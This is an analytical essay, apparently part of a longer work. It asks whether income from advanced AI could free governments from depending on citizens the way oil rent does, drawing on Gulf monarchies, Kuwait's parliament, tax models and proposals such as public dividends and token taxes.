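Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers neglect their people unless an organized mass movement threatens to replace the government. Oman faced such a movement in the 1960s and 1970s, when Marxist rebels based in the southern region of Dhofar fought to overthrow the sultan. Sultan Qaboos, who deposed his father in 1970, spent oil money on schools and hospitals as well as on the war, since welfare could draw supporters away from the rebels. Other threats give a ruler less reason to spend on welfare. Separatists are harder to win over with it because they want their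 own state, and a ruler can pay off rivals inside the palace one by one.

A ruler without oil who faced the same threat might be unable to pay for both soldiers and clinics. Eibl and Hertog tested the argument worldwide and found a lasting benefit only in oil-rich countries where the movement wanted to take over the central government. Fifteen years after such a threat began, secondary school enrollment was 15 percentage points higher than in oil states that had faced none. The evidence on primary schooling was mixed.

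Oman began exporting oil in 1967, while Equatorial Guinea's boom began only in the 1990s, so Oman had about 25 more years to spend the money. That difference complicates the comparison between the two countries, and the worldwide test is better evidence.

These findings cast some doubt on Acemoglu and Robinson's claim that people won't trust a promise of money. Oman's rulers offered welfare instead of the vote, and they kept paying after the rebellion ended. Eibl and Hertog suggest that welfare programs tend to last because cutting them would give opponents a cause to rally around. The sultan could fund the programs and keep control of policy, which he would have lost to an elected parliament.

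A country can also grow richer while its democracy weakens. Brock Smith's *The Resource Curse Exorcised* (2013) examined major resource discoveries since 1950 in countries not previously rich in resources. The discoveries raised incomes and education and reduced infant deaths, but weakened democratic institutions.

### Citizens whose work the state can do without

Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are the closest real examples of states that do not need their citizens' labor. Foreigners make up nearly nine in ten residents of Qatar and the Emirates and about two thirds of Kuwait's. They staff the hospitals and do nearly all the work in private companies. Most citizens who have jobs work for the government, which often employs them as a way of sharing the oil money.

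Citizens of these countries pay no tax on their wages, and the state gives them free schooling and health care, cheap electricity and water, and help with housing. In return, they have little control over the government. They can't vote out the ruler or choose the prime minister, and political parties have no legal standing. In 2021, Qatar held its first legislative council elections, for two thirds of the seats. It abolished them in 2024 after a referendum in which the government reported 90 percent support.

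Military service has not brought citizens a larger say either. The Emirates and Qatar introduced conscription for male citizens in 2014, and Kuwait brought it back in 2017. Foreign workers have also gained no influence, although the economy would stop without them. An employer or the government can send home a worker who causes trouble and recruit another, so the state hardly ever needs a particular person.

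Bahrain, a neighboring monarchy with much less oil, showed in 2011 how a ruler can also avoid depending on citizens for force. When large crowds demanded an elected government, the king could call on police recruited from countries such as Pakistan. These officers had no relatives in the crowd and owed their right to live in Bahrain to the government. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates also sent troops and police to support the king, and the protests failed.

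None of these monarchies was a democracy before oil, so they can't show how a democracy would end. Kuwait comes closest, because it had a parliament with real power. Before oil, Kuwait's rulers relied on merchants for revenue. In 1938 the merchants forced the ruler to accept an elected council, which he closed within months. The political scientist Jill Crystal wrote in *Oil and Politics in the Gulf* (1990) that once oil money arrived, the merchants largely gave up their claim to a political role, and the ruling family made sure the merchants stayed rich.

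Kuwait's 1962 constitution created an assembly with 50 elected members, who could block laws, question ministers and remove them one at a time. In 2006 they voted to remove an emir who was too ill to rule. The assembly was therefore a democratic check, even though its voters paid no income tax and the emir chose the prime minister. Its members often used their power to demand more benefits for citizens, and for years they refused to let the government borrow.

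The assembly was vulnerable because the emir could close it, as emirs did from 1976 to 1981 and again from 1986. It returned in 1992, after Iraq had invaded Kuwait and driven the ruling family into exile. The family needed the loyalty of Kuwaitis and the help of foreign armies to regain the country, and opposition leaders took that opportunity to secure a promise to restore the constitution.

Kuwait held four elections in less than four years, but they failed to end the conflict between the assembly and the cabinet. In May 2024, Emir Mishal al-Ahmad dissolved the newly elected assembly before it had met and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Ruling by decree, the government stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship, many of them women who had gained it through marriage. In March 2025 it gave itself the power to borrow up to 30 billion dinars (close to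 $100 billion), which the assembly had long refused to grant.

There was no mass resistance. Fear of punishment probably kept some people quiet, and many Kuwaitis were tired of the deadlock. But they also had little leverage. They paid no income tax to withhold, and a strike by government clerks would not have stopped the oil. Kuwait's assembly had limited the government for most of six decades without such leverage behind it, but when the emir decided to close it, voters could not withhold anything he needed badly enough to make him reconsider.

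## How far is income from AI like income from oil?

Drago and Laine argue in The Intelligence Curse that advanced AI resembles oil more than it resembles earlier machines. AI and oil both take huge amounts of capital to develop, a few players are likely to control them, and states that profit from them can do without their people's taxes. Drago and Laine suggest we could tell that this danger had arrived if a rich country's revenue started to look like Norway's, about 30 percent of which comes from oil, or Saudi Arabia's, 75 percent of which does.

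AI differs from oil in several ways that matter for democratic checks, and only some of them are reassuring.

| Feature | Oil | AI | Danger compared with oil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the income first | Usually the state | Private companies | Smaller from a self-sufficient ruler, larger from powerful companies |
| Number of producers | Often one state company per country | A few leaders and many followers | Smaller while competition lasts |
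| Can it move abroad? | No | Profits and software can, data centers can't | Smaller, though mainly for the owners |
| Does it run out? | Yes | No, but chips need replacing | Larger |
| Who owns the shares | Mostly the state | Founders, investors and funds | Smaller only if many citizens own them |
| Who buys the product | Largely foreigners | Also the country's own firms and households | Smaller at first |
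| Can it replace officials and soldiers? | No, it only pays them | Partly, and perhaps one day fully | Much larger |

### Who gets the money first

In most countries the oil in the ground belongs to the state, and in most large exporters a state company sells it, so the money reaches the ruler without passing through anyone who could withhold it. AI income, by contrast, goes to private companies first, and the government gets only what it manages to tax.

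This difference could decide whether the record of oil states applies to AI at all. Andersen and Ross found that oil began to hold back democracy at about the time governments took the profits from foreign companies. In the United States, by contrast, landowners can own the oil under their land. By the 1880s one private company, Standard Oil, refined about 90 percent of the country's oil. It became powerful enough to bully railroads and rivals, but the federal government still relied on taxes on imports, alcohol and tobacco, so oil did not free it to ignore taxpayers. In 1911 the Supreme Court ordered the company's breakup.

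In *Oil Is Not a Curse* (2010), a study of five former Soviet republics, Pauline Jones Luong and Erika Weinthal made a general argument of this kind, that the effects of oil depend on who owns it. Where private domestic companies owned it, as in Russia in the 1990s, the companies and the government both wanted predictable taxes and bargained over them. But such an arrangement can end quickly. In 2003 Russian police arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the head of the oil company Yukos, and within a few years a state-controlled company held most of Yukos's assets.

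By Bates and Lien's reasoning, a government that left AI in private hands and taxed it would have to give a few companies most of the influence. The Russian case suggests that even this influence would limit the government only until it was able and willing to seize the companies.

AI companies have a better chance of escaping the state than Yukos had, because they can move profits and software abroad, but a government can block some of these moves. In summer 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's latest models and lifted them a few days later, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). A company that needs permission to sell its products abroad can't easily threaten to leave.

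Shareholders could also make it harder for the government to take the money. If most citizens held AI shares, seizing the companies would anger most voters. But the richest tenth of American households now own nearly nine tenths of household-owned stock. Public listings would let more people buy shares in the leading AI companies, but only if they had savings.

### Stakes and fees

The US government has begun to take some income directly from technology companies. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* lists 43 deals since the start of Donald Trump's second term in which the government received shares or rights to shares. The deals cost about $30 billion. In the largest chip deal, in August 2025, the government paid $8.9 billion for 9.9 percent of Intel. The stake's value later rose as high as $61 billion and then fell to about $41 billion.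 That is less than three days of federal revenue at the rate CBO reported for 2026, and the government would have to sell the shares to get it.

How the government pays for its stakes in companies matters more for democratic checks than how much it pays. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* reports that the government bought its Intel stake with leftover grant money under the CHIPS Act, a law that subsidizes American chipmaking, so it did not need a new appropriation from Congress. Mint reports that many of the deals rest on untested legal authority. If a president sold such shares, the law would require the proceeds to go to the Treasury, and only Congress could release them. A president who ignored that rule would begin to have an income that Congress does not control.

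Charges on chip exports look more like oil rent. In August 2025 the chip designers Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the U.S. government 15 percent of their revenue from certain AI chips sold to China, in return for export licenses. In December Trump set a 25 percent charge for a more powerful Nvidia chip. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and in January 2026 the administration instead put a 25 percent tariff on such chips when they entered the United States from Taiwan on their way to buyers abroad. In each case the government controlled a scarce permission to sell and charged for it without a new vote in Congress. But the income is unreliable, because the Chinese government can tell Chinese companies not to buy the chips.

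The US government had not taken a stake in a leading AI developer by early October 2026. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had floated a plan for each large American AI company to give the public a 5 percent stake. OpenAI's share would be worth $70 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation it was seeking. When TIME asked Trump whether the government might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he replied "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

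The government would still depend on taxpayers if it held such stakes. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, value 5 percent of six large AI and technology companies at about $800 billion. If the government sold a tenth of the original shares each year and their price rose by 10 percent a year, it would collect about $1.4 trillion over a decade. That averages $140 billion a year, or roughly 2.5 percent of current federal revenue. Dividends would add little for some time. Fortune (2026) reported that xAI lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion, and that Anthropic was still approaching its first profitable quarter.

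A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would make the leading AI companies hand over half their voting shares to a public fund, which his office valued at $7 trillion. The fund is meant to share the gains with the public, but half the votes would also give whoever ran it great power over the companies. The result would be closer to a national oil company than anything Trump has proposed. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that even a 2 percent holding in a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion, so the government would gain from helping the company grow. It might then hesitate to regulate that company or support its competitors.

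Abu Dhabi has gone further in turning oil money into AI wealth. Its state-backed fund MGX co-led an Anthropic funding round in February 2026 and aims to manage more than $100 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi's $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). Abu Dhabi's rulers could use this wealth to keep governing without taxing wages after their oil declines. However, most of these assets are shares in foreign companies. Unlike an oil field at home, these shares could be frozen by a foreign government, as Western governments froze much of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022.

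### Would there be much profit to take?

A government can live on AI income only if someone earns large profits from AI. That depends partly on whether AI is a *natural monopoly*, a market that one company can supply more cheaply than two. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argued that the market for the most capable models would tend toward natural monopoly. Training a model is expensive, but each extra answer costs little, so the company with the most customers can spread the training cost across more of them. Its users also supply data that could improve the next model and attract more users.

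Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, dispute this. They accept that only a few companies can build the best models, but argue that others can soon build something nearly as good for much less. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a stronger one for just over $5 million, not counting the research behind it. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million today would cost $12.5 million in two years.

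They also think user data matters less than it used to. Developers now improve models largely through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. A company can write good problems even if it has fewer users.

Goldstein and Salib use an imagined world economy in 2045 to show how competition could limit AI profits. The economy has grown by 10 percent a year to $672 trillion, and four AI companies have automated about 6 percent of it. Each takes in $10 trillion a year but keeps only 1 percent as profit, a margin similar to a grocery chain's, because customers would switch to a rival if it charged more. Their combined profit is $400 billion, or about 0.06 percent of world output. Even if governments took all of it, the money would not be enough to fund any large state.

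In that world AI would do a great deal of work without producing anything comparable to oil rent, but rent could still appear elsewhere in the supply chain. Goldstein and Salib grant that the markets for chips and for the machines that make them look more concentrated than the market for models. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) describes parts of the supply chain as monopolies or oligopolies. An essay from the LPE Project warns that a company that dominated cloud computing could also favor its own models over its customers'. If electricity, land or chips were the scarce input, whoever controlled it could collect the profit that AI companies had competed away.

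The case for competition is strongest for ordinary office uses, where a model six months behind may be good enough, and weaker where rivals fight each other directly. An army whose drones are six months behind could lose, so it might pay almost anything for the best model. If AI took over AI research itself, a leader might also use its head start to extend its lead, and past cost trends would be a poor guide to how quickly others could catch up.

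Competition would make it harder for a ruler to live on AI profits, but it would not restore anyone's wages. Workers could lose their leverage even if the savings from replacing them went to consumers as lower prices.

### What happens to the budget when wages shrink

The effect on tax revenue depends on tax rates as well as wages. In a rough model of an OECD country with a national income of 100, wages, including employers' contributions, make up 55 and capital income makes up 45. Taxes on work take 26 percent of wages, taxes on capital income and property equal 20 percent of capital income, and consumption taxes raise 10.6. Taxes on work therefore provide about 42 percent of revenue, close to the OECD average. The table shows what happens if wages fall to half and then a tenth of their present share while tax rates and total consumption stay the same.

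| | Present share | Half | A tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 55 | 27.5 | 5.5 |
| Capital income | 45 | 72.5 | 94.5 |
| Taxes on work | 14.3 | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| Taxes on capital income and property | 9.0 | 14.5 | 18.9 |
| Consumption taxes | 10.6 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| Total revenue | 33.9 | 32.3 | 30.9 |
| Share of revenue from taxes on work | 42% | 22% | 5% |

Total revenue falls by less than a tenth, because the government taxes capital income almost as heavily as wages. Raising the rate on capital income from 20 to about 23 percent would make up the loss. Collecting the tax would be harder than setting the rate. If companies moved profits abroad and the government got only 10 percent of the additional capital income, revenue in the last column would be 26, nearly a quarter below its present level.

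As wages shrink as a share of national income, taxpayers lose leverage much faster than the government loses revenue. If wages fell to half their present share, a complete refusal to pay taxes on work would cost the government about 7 percent of national income, which few governments could cover for long. At a tenth of their present share, it would cost 1.4 percent, and many governments already borrow more than that every year. Taxpayers could lose this leverage without becoming poor. If the economy had also grown tenfold, total wages would be as high as they are now, but the government would still hardly need the tax on them.

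Households would still pay consumption taxes, but these taxes would give them little leverage if they lived on public payments. A family that received 100 from the government and paid 15 of it back in sales tax would be returning the government's own money.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, show why higher taxes on wages could not solve the problem. In their model, the most that a labor tax can raise, as a share of national output, is

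*s* / (1 + *εs*)

where *s* is the share of output that goes to labor and *ε* measures how strongly people reduce their work when their take-home pay falls. If *ε* is 0.5, a 10 percent cut in take-home pay reduces work by about 5 percent. A labor share of 55 percent could then yield up to 43 percent of output in tax. A share of 5.5 percent could yield only about 5 percent of output, even at the revenue-maximizing rate of 97 percent.

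They recommend relying on consumption taxes first. Someone who lives on dividends pays the tax when she spends the money, but she has no reason to save less, because the tax is the same whether she spends now or later. A consumption tax would have to be about 37.5 percent to replace all American taxes. They would also tax rents heavily. In tax economics, *rent* is any return above what an investor needs to go ahead. If a data center earns 20 a year and its owners would have built it for 8, the government can take the other 12 without discouraging them, though in practice it can rarely tell how much they needed.

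Consumption taxes would fail too if AI systems, or a few owners who already had everything they wanted, put most of their income into more machines. In that case, Korinek and Lockwood favor taxing the machines' capital directly. In the simplest version of their model, the best rate is about 4 percent a year. A higher rate would give people more now but leave less capital to tax later.

This analysis shows that a government could fund itself and support its people without taxing wages. It doesn't show that a government would choose to support them, because the model assumes a planner who wants to make people better off. The worry about democracy is that a government might have no reason to act like this planner. Korinek holds an unpaid position on an advisory council at Anthropic, though the company had no input into the paper.

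Taxing AI profits might not raise enough to compensate displaced workers in the early years. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, find that when a monopoly first begins to replace workers, its profits grow more slowly than the workers' losses, so the government also has to tax the engineers and other specialists whose pay is rising. Later the profits become large enough. If AI companies compete instead, the money has to come from taxing the specialists throughout. A government could thus depend for years on a small group of highly paid workers, who would gain some of the leverage that others had lost. This result assumes that building AI always takes human labor, so it would not hold under full automation.

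The technology policy think tank ITIF (2026) rejects the premise that AI will permanently destroy labor income. It warns that moving taxes from labor to capital could slow the adoption of AI and weaken American competitiveness. If ITIF is right about wages, the scenario in the last column of the table will never occur. Even if it is wrong about wages, companies could use its warning to resist the taxes a government needed to replace lost revenue.

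### Where AI goes further than oil

Oil production eventually declines, and Andersen, Hamang and Ross found that oil states usually became more democratic when it did. Rulers who expect their oil to run out also have a reason to prepare their people for other work. The Intelligence Curse cites Saudi Arabia, which has tried to build up other industries while loosening restrictions on women. The timing fits the theory, but it doesn't prove that the push for new industries caused the loosening. A government living on AI would have no reason to expect its income to run out the way oil does.

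A state that lived on income from AI would still need new chips, because chips wear out or become obsolete within several years. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced ones with machines from the Dutch company ASML. Until the state could make everything it needed, foreign governments could cut off part of its AI income, but its own citizens could do so only if they worked in that supply chain.

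People might keep some influence as customers. An oil exporter can sell its oil abroad even if its citizens have no money, whereas many AI companies sell to local households and to firms that serve them. These companies would lose sales if wages collapsed, so they benefit when people have money to spend. But each company would prefer others to pay for that. Drago and Laine expect businesses that serve ordinary customers to shrink while the remaining companies trade land, energy, computing power and robots with one another and with governments. The protection people get from being customers therefore depends on how much of the economy still produces things for them.

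The greatest difference is that AI can do the work of government. A ruler with oil income has to hire people to turn that money into power. Hugo Chávez needed replacements for the oil workers he dismissed, and Bahrain's king needed foreign police whose loyalty he could buy. Capable enough AI would make these recruits unnecessary.

A government that bought its policing and administration from private AI companies would depend on them for far more than tax revenue, because they could switch off the systems it used to govern. It would therefore have a strong reason to take control of those systems. If it succeeded, it would no longer need citizens or companies to carry out its orders, and no oil state has ever been in that position.

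## What else could hold a government to account?

Britain and the United States let people keep their votes after ending conscription, and Norway remained a democracy after finding oil. A democratic check can evidently survive the loss of one of the needs that helped create it. Full labor automation would remove nearly all of those needs at once, so the checks would have to depend on something other than citizens' work.

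### Agreeing on when a ruler has gone too far

A population acting together can defeat almost any ruler, but a ruler usually harms one group at a time. Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997) treats limits on government as a *coordination problem*, in which people succeed by acting together but each has to guess what the others will do.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, a ruler takes 3 from group A. Groups A and B can each resist, but a group that resists loses 1. The ruler gives the 3 back if both resist and keeps it if only one does.

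| | Group B resists | Group B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Group A resists | A loses 1, B loses 1 | A loses 4, B loses nothing |
| Group A stays out | A loses 3, B loses 1 | A loses 3, B loses nothing |

Group B does better by staying out, whatever group A does. A would have to resist alone, so it gives up. B has a reason to help only if the ruler might turn on B next and A will remember who helped. B loses 1 now by helping. If the ruler later turns on B, A's help cuts B's loss from 3 to 1, so helping is worthwhile if B's chance of being the next target is more than 50%.

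The groups also have to agree on what counts as an abuse. A constitution helps by stating the limits in advance, so that each group knows when to resist and expects the others to do the same. Weingast applied the idea to England's Glorious Revolution. In the early 1680s the Tories stood by while Charles II drove their Whig rivals out of town governments. His brother James II then turned on the Tories, and in 1688 members of both parties backed the invasion that removed him. In 1689 the Declaration of Rights listed things no king could do.

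People who know their constitution could still recognize an abuse after machines had taken over their work, and AI might help them organize. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi that AI tools could let a majority push for its interests faster than before, but would also help people planning a coup.

But resistance restrains a ruler only if he loses something by it. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) traces the force of law partly to ordinary people's coordinated "withdrawals of cooperation". If a ruler gains 3 by seizing a group's property but loses 10 when workers, taxpayers and soldiers stop cooperating, he gives in. If machines have cut that loss to 1, he can take 3 from each of the two groups and end up 5 better off, even though everyone knows he has broken the constitution.

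A ruler's own allies might defend a court after the public had lost the power to do so. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008), the economist Roger Myerson modeled leaders who compete for power and need supporters to win it. Supporters fear that a leader will cheat them after he wins, so a leader who answers to nobody can recruit only limited support. He does better by organizing his supporters into a court that could bring him down. A leader whose machines fought for him would need fewer supporters and so have less reason to create such a court. If a few generals and company heads still needed one another, they might keep a court to settle their own disputes, but it would have no reason to protect anyone else.

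Constitutions often fail even where rulers need people. In *Constitutional Stability and the Deferential Court*, Mittal and Weingast cite research showing that the median democracy lasts sixteen years.

### Rich democracies seldom fall

The record is much better in rich countries. In *Modernization*, Przeworski and Limongi (1997) followed 135 countries from about 1950 to 1990. The table groups their results by income per person, in 1985 dollars adjusted for local prices.

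| Income per person | Years of democracy observed | Democracies that fell | Chance of falling in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | 72 | 9 | 12.5% |
| $1,001–2,000 | 245 | 14 | 5.7% |
| $2,001–4,000 | 334 | 12 | 3.6% |
| $4,001–7,000 | 341 | 4 | 1.2% |
| Above $7,000 | 619 | 0 | 0% |

The richest country to lose its democracy was Argentina, which had an income of $6,055 per person in 1975. Above that level, 32 democracies lasted a combined 736 years and none collapsed, even in recessions. Education also helped democracies survive, but income had a much stronger effect.

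Przeworski and Limongi suggest an explanation that doesn't depend on labor. A party that loses an election still gets some share of the country's income. It could instead fight to set up a dictatorship and take all of it, but extra money matters less to people who already have plenty, and a rich country takes longer to recover from the damage from such a fight. Losing an election is therefore easier to accept in a rich country. If AI made everyone much richer, accepting a loss should become easier still.

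The explanation requires that people expect a decent share under democracy and that fighting for power puts a lot at risk. Automation could remove both conditions. Someone who could seize the government with a few thousand machines, without damaging any factories, would risk much less than an Argentine general did. Owners who expected voters to take most of their wealth might also see more to gain from a dictatorship, however rich they already were.

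The evidence also comes from societies that needed workers. Przeworski and Limongi left out six countries that got at least half their income from oil, the ones that most resemble an automated state. Even for ordinary economies, 736 years without a collapse doesn't prove the risk is zero. If the true risk were 0.4 percent a year, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing no collapse in that time, and the risk over fifty years would be about 18 percent.

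Income has also been a poor predictor of whether democracy survives in some regions. *Level of Development and Democracy* examined Latin America from 1945 to 1996 and found that some democracies survived despite low incomes, while others failed despite fairly high ones. In its 2020 report, the V-Dem Institute, which rates political systems, stopped classifying Hungary as a democracy, though the country was by then far richer than Argentina had been in 1975. An elected majority had weakened Hungary's courts and press over several years, without a military coup.

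Wealth may protect dictatorships too. In Przeworski and Limongi's data, a dictatorship had a 6.4 percent chance of falling in a given year when income was between $5,001 and $6,000, but a 3.3 percent chance above $7,000. The second figure rests on a single fall in 30 years of observations, so it could easily be due to chance. If the pattern is real, democracy would be hard to restore in a rich country that lost it.

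### Voters who no longer work

Retired people are the most familiar example of citizens whose labor the state doesn't need. Most can't strike, and few could fight, yet elected governments treat them well. OECD countries spend close to 8 percent of national income on public pensions. Britain's "triple lock" normally raises the state pension each year by inflation, wage growth or 2.5 percent, whichever is highest. In March 2024 Swiss voters voted to give pensioners a thirteenth monthly payment each year.

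Older people get much of this influence by voting. In the 2020 American presidential election, turnout was 76 percent among citizens aged 65 to 74 and 51 percent among those aged 18 to 24, according to the Census Bureau. Older Americans were not always so active. The political scientist Andrea Campbell argued in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that the growth of Social Security, the public pension program, helped change that by giving them an income, free time in retirement, and a benefit to defend. This suggests that people can gain political influence after they stop working, partly because the government pays them.

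Retirees also have allies who work. Most workers hope to retire, and many have parents who would need their help if pensions fell. In 1995 the French prime minister, Alain Juppé, tried to make public employees work longer for a full pension. He dropped the plan after railway and metro workers stopped the trains for about three weeks, which retirees could not have done.

Russian pensioners won concessions largely by themselves. In January 2005 they blocked roads after the government replaced free bus travel and other benefits with small cash payments. The government brought forward a pension increase and restored much of the cheap travel. The protesters had little economic power and could not count on fair elections, so this case supports the idea that a crowd can have leverage even when the state doesn't need its labor. But the government would have needed human police to clear the roads,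 and many officers might have refused to beat people their grandparents' age.

The treatment of retirees is therefore good evidence that elected politicians will look after people who don't work. It doesn't show that politicians would keep holding elections if nobody worked, because no country has had an electorate made up entirely of retirees.

### Institutions built for human speed

Elections could also continue but lose their effect. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the career advice group 80,000 Hours, argues that today's checks suit "a world which runs on human labour". If AI sped up events enough, election cycles could become too slow for voters to influence important decisions.

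Hadshar doesn't expect a country like the United States to take away the vote. In the scenario she described to Qureshi, party insiders help choose candidates using AI systems from large technology companies, which favor candidates the companies like. Nobody has a job, so the candidates compete over who will pay voters the most. Voters are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a few very wealthy people settle foreign policy and investment among themselves. This is a story rather than a forecast, but it describes a government that could serve voters as well as today's governments serve pensioners and still escape the voters' control.

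Automation could also remove the people inside government who help checks work. In the full interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar says that AI might replace the public employees and court staff who would otherwise oppose a power grab, and that AI systems may have no good way to report wrongdoing. A judge could then keep her authority but never learn that a ministry had ignored her ruling.

If a ministry revised its surveillance system every week, it could make about 200 changes in a four-year term, and a court that took a year to decide a case would be ruling on a system that had since changed about fifty times. Courts and legislatures can act much faster when someone breaks the rules openly. South Korea's legislators ended martial law within hours, and in September 2019 Britain's Supreme Court took two weeks to overturn the prime minister's suspension of Parliament. Weekly revisions would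 give judges no comparable event to react to.

One remedy Hadshar favors is to give several branches of government access to the best AI systems. A court with its own system could examine each revision on the day the ministry made it. This would work only if the ministry had a reason to open its records to the court's system and couldn't switch off the court's computer.

### Paying citizens before the government

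Some proposals try to make a government depend on its citizens even though it doesn't need their work. *Addressing the Natural Resource Curse* (2003), by the economists Xavier Sala-i-Martin and Arvind Subramanian, proposed paying Nigeria's oil money to adults in equal shares, so that the government would have to raise taxes to pay for public services. Nigeria had earned about $350 billion from oil over 35 years, yet the share of its people living on less than a dollar a day had risen from 36 percent in 1970 to almost 70 percent in 2000.

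In an AI economy, a public fund might pay each adult 1,000 a month, and the government might then tax 300 of it. People would see the deduction and might ask how the government spent the money. The experiments in Ghana and Uganda give some support to this idea, because people put more pressure on leaders when they felt that public revenue belonged to them.

However, the tax would give citizens much less leverage than a tax on wages. A worker can stop working, which ends both the wage and the tax on it, but a citizen can't make the AI companies less profitable by refusing her dividend. If she refused to pay the 300, the government could deduct it from her dividend.

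Alaska has tested the first half of the idea. A 1976 constitutional amendment created a fund for part of the state's oil income, and since 1982 the fund has paid residents a yearly dividend. The dividend is so popular that in 1999, when the state asked voters whether it could spend some of the fund's earnings on government, 83 percent said no. In 2016, when oil revenue was low, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, so each resident got $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. The state's Supreme Court upheld the veto, and since 2018 the legislature has regularly used the fund's earnings to pay for government as well as dividends.

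The fund's principal has been much safer than the dividend. The constitution forbids the legislature to spend the principal, and no legislature has. Voters wanted to protect the dividend too, but it was protected only by an ordinary law, which was not enough even in a state with free elections. The constitutional rule works because Alaska's officials obey the courts, and a government that stopped obeying them could spend both the principal and the dividend money. Alaska's experience also can't tell us whether taxing a dividend makes people more demanding, because the state has had no income tax since 1980.

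In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) compare ways of sharing the income from AI. They expect physical equipment such as chips and robots to be the scarce input in an automated economy, so the owners of that equipment would receive a growing share of all income. Taxes on other things would therefore do little to reduce inequality in the long run. They favor *universal basic capital*, which gives everyone a share of the equipment, or a basic income financed by taxes on capital.

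Growiec and colleagues are concerned with inequality, and either policy could reduce it, but shares would protect people from a government better than a basic income would. A legislature could end a basic income by leaving it out of the next budget, whereas it would have to take shares away from millions of owners, many of whom would go to court. This protection would last only as long as people kept their shares. In 1992 Russia began giving every citizen a voucher that could buy shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and before long a small group controlled much of Russian industry. A universal basic capital scheme would probably have to ban sales, at least for a time.

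### A tax on AI's output

Another way to collect the money is a *token tax*. Language models process text in small pieces called tokens, and providers usually bill customers by the number they use. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose adding a percentage to that bill. At 10 percent, a provider would owe the government 10 cents for every $1 it charged a customer. The tax would apply only to final use, so a company would not pay it on AI it used to make something else.

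A provider could try to underreport its tokens. Irwin and colleagues would therefore have the cloud companies that run the models check the numbers in three steps:

1. The cloud company estimates the token count from outside, without inspecting how the model works.
2. If that fails, it charges a standard amount based on average use.
3. If that also fails, it inspects the model's internal operation.

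The government would collect the tax where people use AI, not where the model runs. A country with no AI companies could then raise revenue from its residents' use of an American model. People who ran a model on their own computers could still avoid the tax, which Irwin and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

Irwin and colleagues want governments to adopt a token tax early. Like Drago and Laine, they fear that a state living on AI revenue will neglect its citizens, and they think such a state would have no reason to pass the tax. Acting early makes sense, but the tax is a poor safeguard against neglect. A government funded by the tax would be living on AI revenue, and its citizens would have no more to withhold than before. The cloud companies would gain leverage, since the government would need them to count the tokens. A later government could keep the tax and cut the benefits it was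 meant to fund.

### Does public money make people more dependent?

Kulveit and colleagues object more broadly that redistribution through the state would make people depend on the state even more. A worker who criticizes the government today usually still gets paid, because her employer needs her. If all her income came from a public agency, the agency could stop it. The government would gain this power over her just as it stopped needing anything from her, so a policy that solved the economic problem could leave citizens with even less political power.

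Kuwait shows how such a power can work. When its government stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship, many risked losing the benefits that came with it. Those who kept their citizenship could see what they might lose by speaking out.

Refusing public money wouldn't make people independent. Without wages or public payments, most people would have to rely on the charity of the machines' owners, whom they couldn't vote out. If they did receive public payments, their dependence on the state would vary with who could stop the payments and how easily. An official who reviews each claim can punish a critic quietly. If every adult gets the same amount automatically, an official who wants to punish a critic has to make an exception that other people can see and a court can reverse. Trustees could run the fund that makes the payments, with the legislature, the courts and the recipients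 each choosing some of them, so that no minister controlled it alone.

Campbell's findings on Social Security also count against Kulveit and colleagues' objection, since older Americans became more politically active as they came to rely on public money. But they had free elections and courts that enforced their rights. Automatic payments would offer much the same protection while those institutions worked. A ruler who could ignore elections and courts could also change the payment formula or replace the trustees, and the objection would then be right.

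### Something to withhold

Drago and Laine would rather keep people economically useful. In The Intelligence Curse, they argue that incentives shape societies more than institutions do in the long run, so a lasting remedy has to change the incentives. They say one way to do this is to choose which technologies to build, and they use ancient weapons to show how technology affects power. Bronze was scarce, so the small elite who could fight with it ruled. Power spread out again with iron, which was plentiful enough to arm a large part of the population.

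They want developers to build AI that helps people do valuable work rather than simply replacing them. They also call for technologies that improve institutions and prevent any one company, government or small group from monopolizing advanced AI. Better coordination tools might help too, but they expect AI to replace workers before those tools are ready.

A formula that Growiec and colleagues use to combine human and machine thinking shows how much depends on the kind of AI that people build:

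*S* = (*βH*<sup>*ω*</sup> + (1 − *β*)*A*<sup>*ω*</sup>)<sup>1/*ω*</sup>

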